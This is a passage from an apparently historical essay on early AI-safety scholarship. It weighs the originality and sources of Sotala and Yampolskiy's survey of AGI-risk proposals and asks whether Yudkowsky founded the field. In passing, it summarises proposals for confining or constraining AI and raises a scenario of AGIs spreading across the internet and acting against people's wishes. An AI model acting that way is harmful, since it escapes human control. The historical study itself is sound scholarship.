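"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" lists Oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions, under internal constraints, though it could easily count as externally constrained. Chalmers had also put it there, among limits on what an AI is able to do, which is further evidence that Sotala and Yampolskiy borrowed from him. He thought an oracle might be a useful first step but would probably prove unstable in the long run, and their verdict is close to his. Their argument was different, because they expected owners to release their oracles, while he expected people to build autonomous AIs anyway,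 if only by emulating brains.

Sotala and Yampolskiy seem to have overlooked Chalmers on one proposal. He suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first AIs would strongly prefer not to create further systems. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. In their section on programmed restrictions, Sotala and Yampolskiy credit a similar idea, that AGIs should not improve themselves too fast, to a 2012 article by Goertzel and Pitt.

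"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" mainly added a class of societal proposals to Chalmers's scheme. Chalmers had noted that financial or military competition might lead people to ignore any constraints, but he largely set aside the question of how to impose them. The societal proposals, which include regulation, surveillance and funding, concern that question.

The survey also drew on Yampolskiy's own work. In a note on its first page, Sotala and Yampolskiy say that they expand on "some of the discussion" in one of his earlier papers and review much additional material, but they do not say which parts come from that paper. His account of confinement, from another paper, adapts a computer security problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson had described in 1973: how to stop a program from leaking the information it handles.

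### Relay, results or synthesis

Comments by the papers' own writers lend some support to the view that the papers merely relayed other people's ideas. Muehlhauser told Vance that most of the institute's papers borrowed heavily from online posts, and Sotala and Yampolskiy describe their main purpose as summarising existing work.

Even some of the survey's verdicts were borrowed. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Muehlhauser and Salamon when they doubt that an AGI Nanny's goals would be easier to define than those of a freer AGI. They criticise Armstrong's chain of AI guardians, but report that he had already admitted several of its problems. They also rely on Armstrong and Sotala's paper when they argue that nobody should be confident about when AGI will arrive.

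The charge fits Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter well. It also fits much of Muehlhauser and Helm's, although they connected Yudkowsky's thesis about values to experiments he had not drawn on in his thought experiments about wishes. The connection was useful, even if they overstated what it proved.

It is much harder to argue that the work on predictions only passed on existing ideas. Armstrong and Sotala tested folklore about predicted dates and found little support for the belief that people expect AI just in time to save themselves, so they were not simply repeating the folklore. The volunteers' score for Kurzweil's predictions was also new evidence, whatever its faults. The counterfactual check is a smaller contribution, because historians had long asked what would have happened if events had gone differently. Armstrong turned that question into a named test for forecasts.

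The survey has a few original points as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a takeoff could look soft for its first ten years and then turn hard after a breakthrough in hardware. Most of the proposals they review assume either a soft or a hard takeoff, so a switch would cause problems for people who had chosen a response suited to slow change. Their mistaken claim that automation could make research ninety-nine times faster also seems to be original.

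Sotala argued for synthesis when he posted *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. He wrote that before the survey, he and his co-authors had met nobody who knew all the proposals, and "even we ourselves weren't familiar with all of them". Collecting the arguments lets readers compare them, which may reveal something that no single author had noticed.

The survey, for example, compares two earlier proposals. Hall had suggested that moral AGIs would keep the unsafe ones in check, and Hanson had suggested a legal order that both humans and AGIs would want to uphold. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that both depend on a society strong enough to stop a misbehaving AGI, and therefore on most of its AGIs being safe. They conclude that proposals for AGIs to police one another are variants of internal constraints. A funder would learn from this that two apparently independent approaches could fail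 for the same reason.

They also answered one critic by pointing out a tension in his own work, which required no new theory of intelligence. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, argued that a stand-alone computer would always lose to the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. They replied that AGIs could spread across the internet, and noted that Heylighen himself had compared many of the global brain's features to the mechanisms of the human brain. AGIs might then come to make up most of the global brain and act against the wishes of the rest.

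A survey has to be right about who proposed what, which weakens this defence. The corrigendum of May 2015 reprints 33 entries in the reference list, for works by Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and Yudkowsky. For the five months before that, a reader who looked up Hanson's argument that employers would copy uploaded workers found the title of a paper on using betting markets in government. Newcomers, one of the groups the survey was for, probably could not have spotted the mistake, though experts could have.

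The two Springer chapters mostly restated and reorganized the institute's arguments, while the predictions papers produced new results. The survey was valuable because it brought scattered proposals together.

### Whether Yudkowsky created the field

Barnett and colleagues treat Yudkowsky as the AI safety community's central figure, and Transformer reports that many prominent researchers joined the field because of his writings. The survey papers do not credit him alone. "The notion of catastrophic AGI risk is not new", Sotala and Yampolskiy write, citing Butler's article of 1863 and Good's of 1965 among others. Muehlhauser and Salamon list ten earlier authors, including Yudkowsky, who had written on the questions they discuss.

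Several people came to parts of the subject independently of Yudkowsky. Eric Drexler discussed confining AI in 1986. Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s, years before he saw Yudkowsky's website. In his reply, he says the idea felt like his own, but that others, such as Moravec, had probably influenced him. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999, the year before Yudkowsky co-founded the institute.

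Yudkowsky was also not the only person writing about how to give such machines good values. He finished *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, the year Hibbard published his proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and Goertzel posted an essay on AI morality in 2002. Yudkowsky was therefore not alone in working on the question for long, though the dates do not show whether the three worked independently.

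Yudkowsky still contributed a great deal. He supplied the institute's main account of why an AI's goals would be hard to specify, and he founded both the institute and the forum where people debated that account. Sotala and Yampolskiy took from him the distinction between technical and philosophical failure, and the warning that some kinds of AGI might be fundamentally unsafe however carefully people built them.

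They also used his argument that AGI may arrive before uploading. He wrote that it is easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to keep a bird alive while enlarging it until it can carry passengers. They answered with their own analogy, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. The survey presented his argument, like most of what they took from him, as one side of a debate.

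The evidence therefore supports calling Yudkowsky a founder, and perhaps the most important one for the community around the institute, but not the only one. In 2014 the field had no agreed name. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it "AGI ethics", noted that this term was not established, and mentioned "AI safety engineering", from Yampolskiy's own papers, as an alternative. The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security.

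### Why reference counts mislead

Counting references would make Yudkowsky look like a minor figure. He wrote eight of the survey's 313 references alone, or fewer than 3 per cent, while Goertzel wrote nine alone, Hibbard eight and Bostrom seven. Including co-authored works, Goertzel has at least 15, Bostrom at least 12 and Yudkowsky at least nine, so Yudkowsky's rank depends partly on how you count co-authored works.

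Such counts also give a work the same weight whether the authors cite it once or throughout. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is one entry, but Sotala and Yampolskiy cite it at least 18 times, on subjects from the definition of intelligence to the proofs an AI might need before modifying itself. Hibbard, by contrast, has one entry for his 2001 proposal and another for the article in which he withdrew it.

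A survey of proposals also favours people who have made many of them. Someone who convinced the authors that the problem mattered, but suggested only one solution, might appear once. Authors also seldom cite what they have absorbed from years of reading and conversation. Sotala and Yampolskiy even use Chalmers's two categories, which came from a recent published article, without crediting him for them.

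Authors seeking academic standing had another reason to cite widely. Muehlhauser had wanted papers to make the institute look less like a cult. Citing mostly one self-taught writer would have made it look more like one, whereas citing ten earlier authors, some of them eminent, showed that the question was not just one man's concern. The citations were honest, since those authors had written on the question, but this motive makes a long and varied reference list poor evidence of where the citing authors first met an idea.

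The survey openly includes eight works by Yudkowsky in its academic reference list, though most had never appeared in a journal. Seven of the entries point to web pages, three of them LessWrong posts, which an author more concerned with status might have left out.

In a later list of defenders of the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad names two philosophers, Chalmers and Bostrom, and three figures from the history of AI, Good, Solomonoff and Stuart Russell. He leaves out Yudkowsky, although Chalmers had said in print that he first came across the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website. Thorstad was choosing people whose standing would show philosophers that the hypothesis was worth answering, so his list is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

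### Work by people who were not authors

Crediting a single founder also overlooks many other people's work. Sotala and Yampolskiy's acknowledgements give special thanks to Häggström, and to Muehlhauser for extensive help throughout the writing. They also thank 47 other people by name, two anonymous reviewers and several LessWrong users. Yudkowsky is not on the list, though he may still have influenced the survey.

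At least 22 of the 47 had written works that the survey cites, among them Goertzel, Hibbard, Hanson, Omohundro and Armstrong. They could correct the survey's account of their own proposals, as Berglas did. This was a useful check that ordinary referees could not have provided, since no two of them would have known so many of the proposals at first hand. But people commenting on a summary of their own work may be slower to notice that it omits someone else's.

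Most of what the commenters contributed can't be traced. Sotala opened the 2012 draft to the public for a week, then hid it while he worked through the comments, so as not to annoy future publishers. The final acknowledgements don't show whether a commenter corrected a date or changed a conclusion.

The institute had also helped produce some of the academic work that its researchers later cited. Chalmers's article grew out of the institute's 2009 summit, and he thanked Carl Shulman, who worked there, for comments on it. His philosophical analysis was his own, but he was not a wholly independent source for Muehlhauser and Salamon.

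The evidence on predictions was the most original part of the papers. Wang and Potter built the collection of predictions and volunteers scored Kurzweil's, but none of them is an author of the papers that reported the results.
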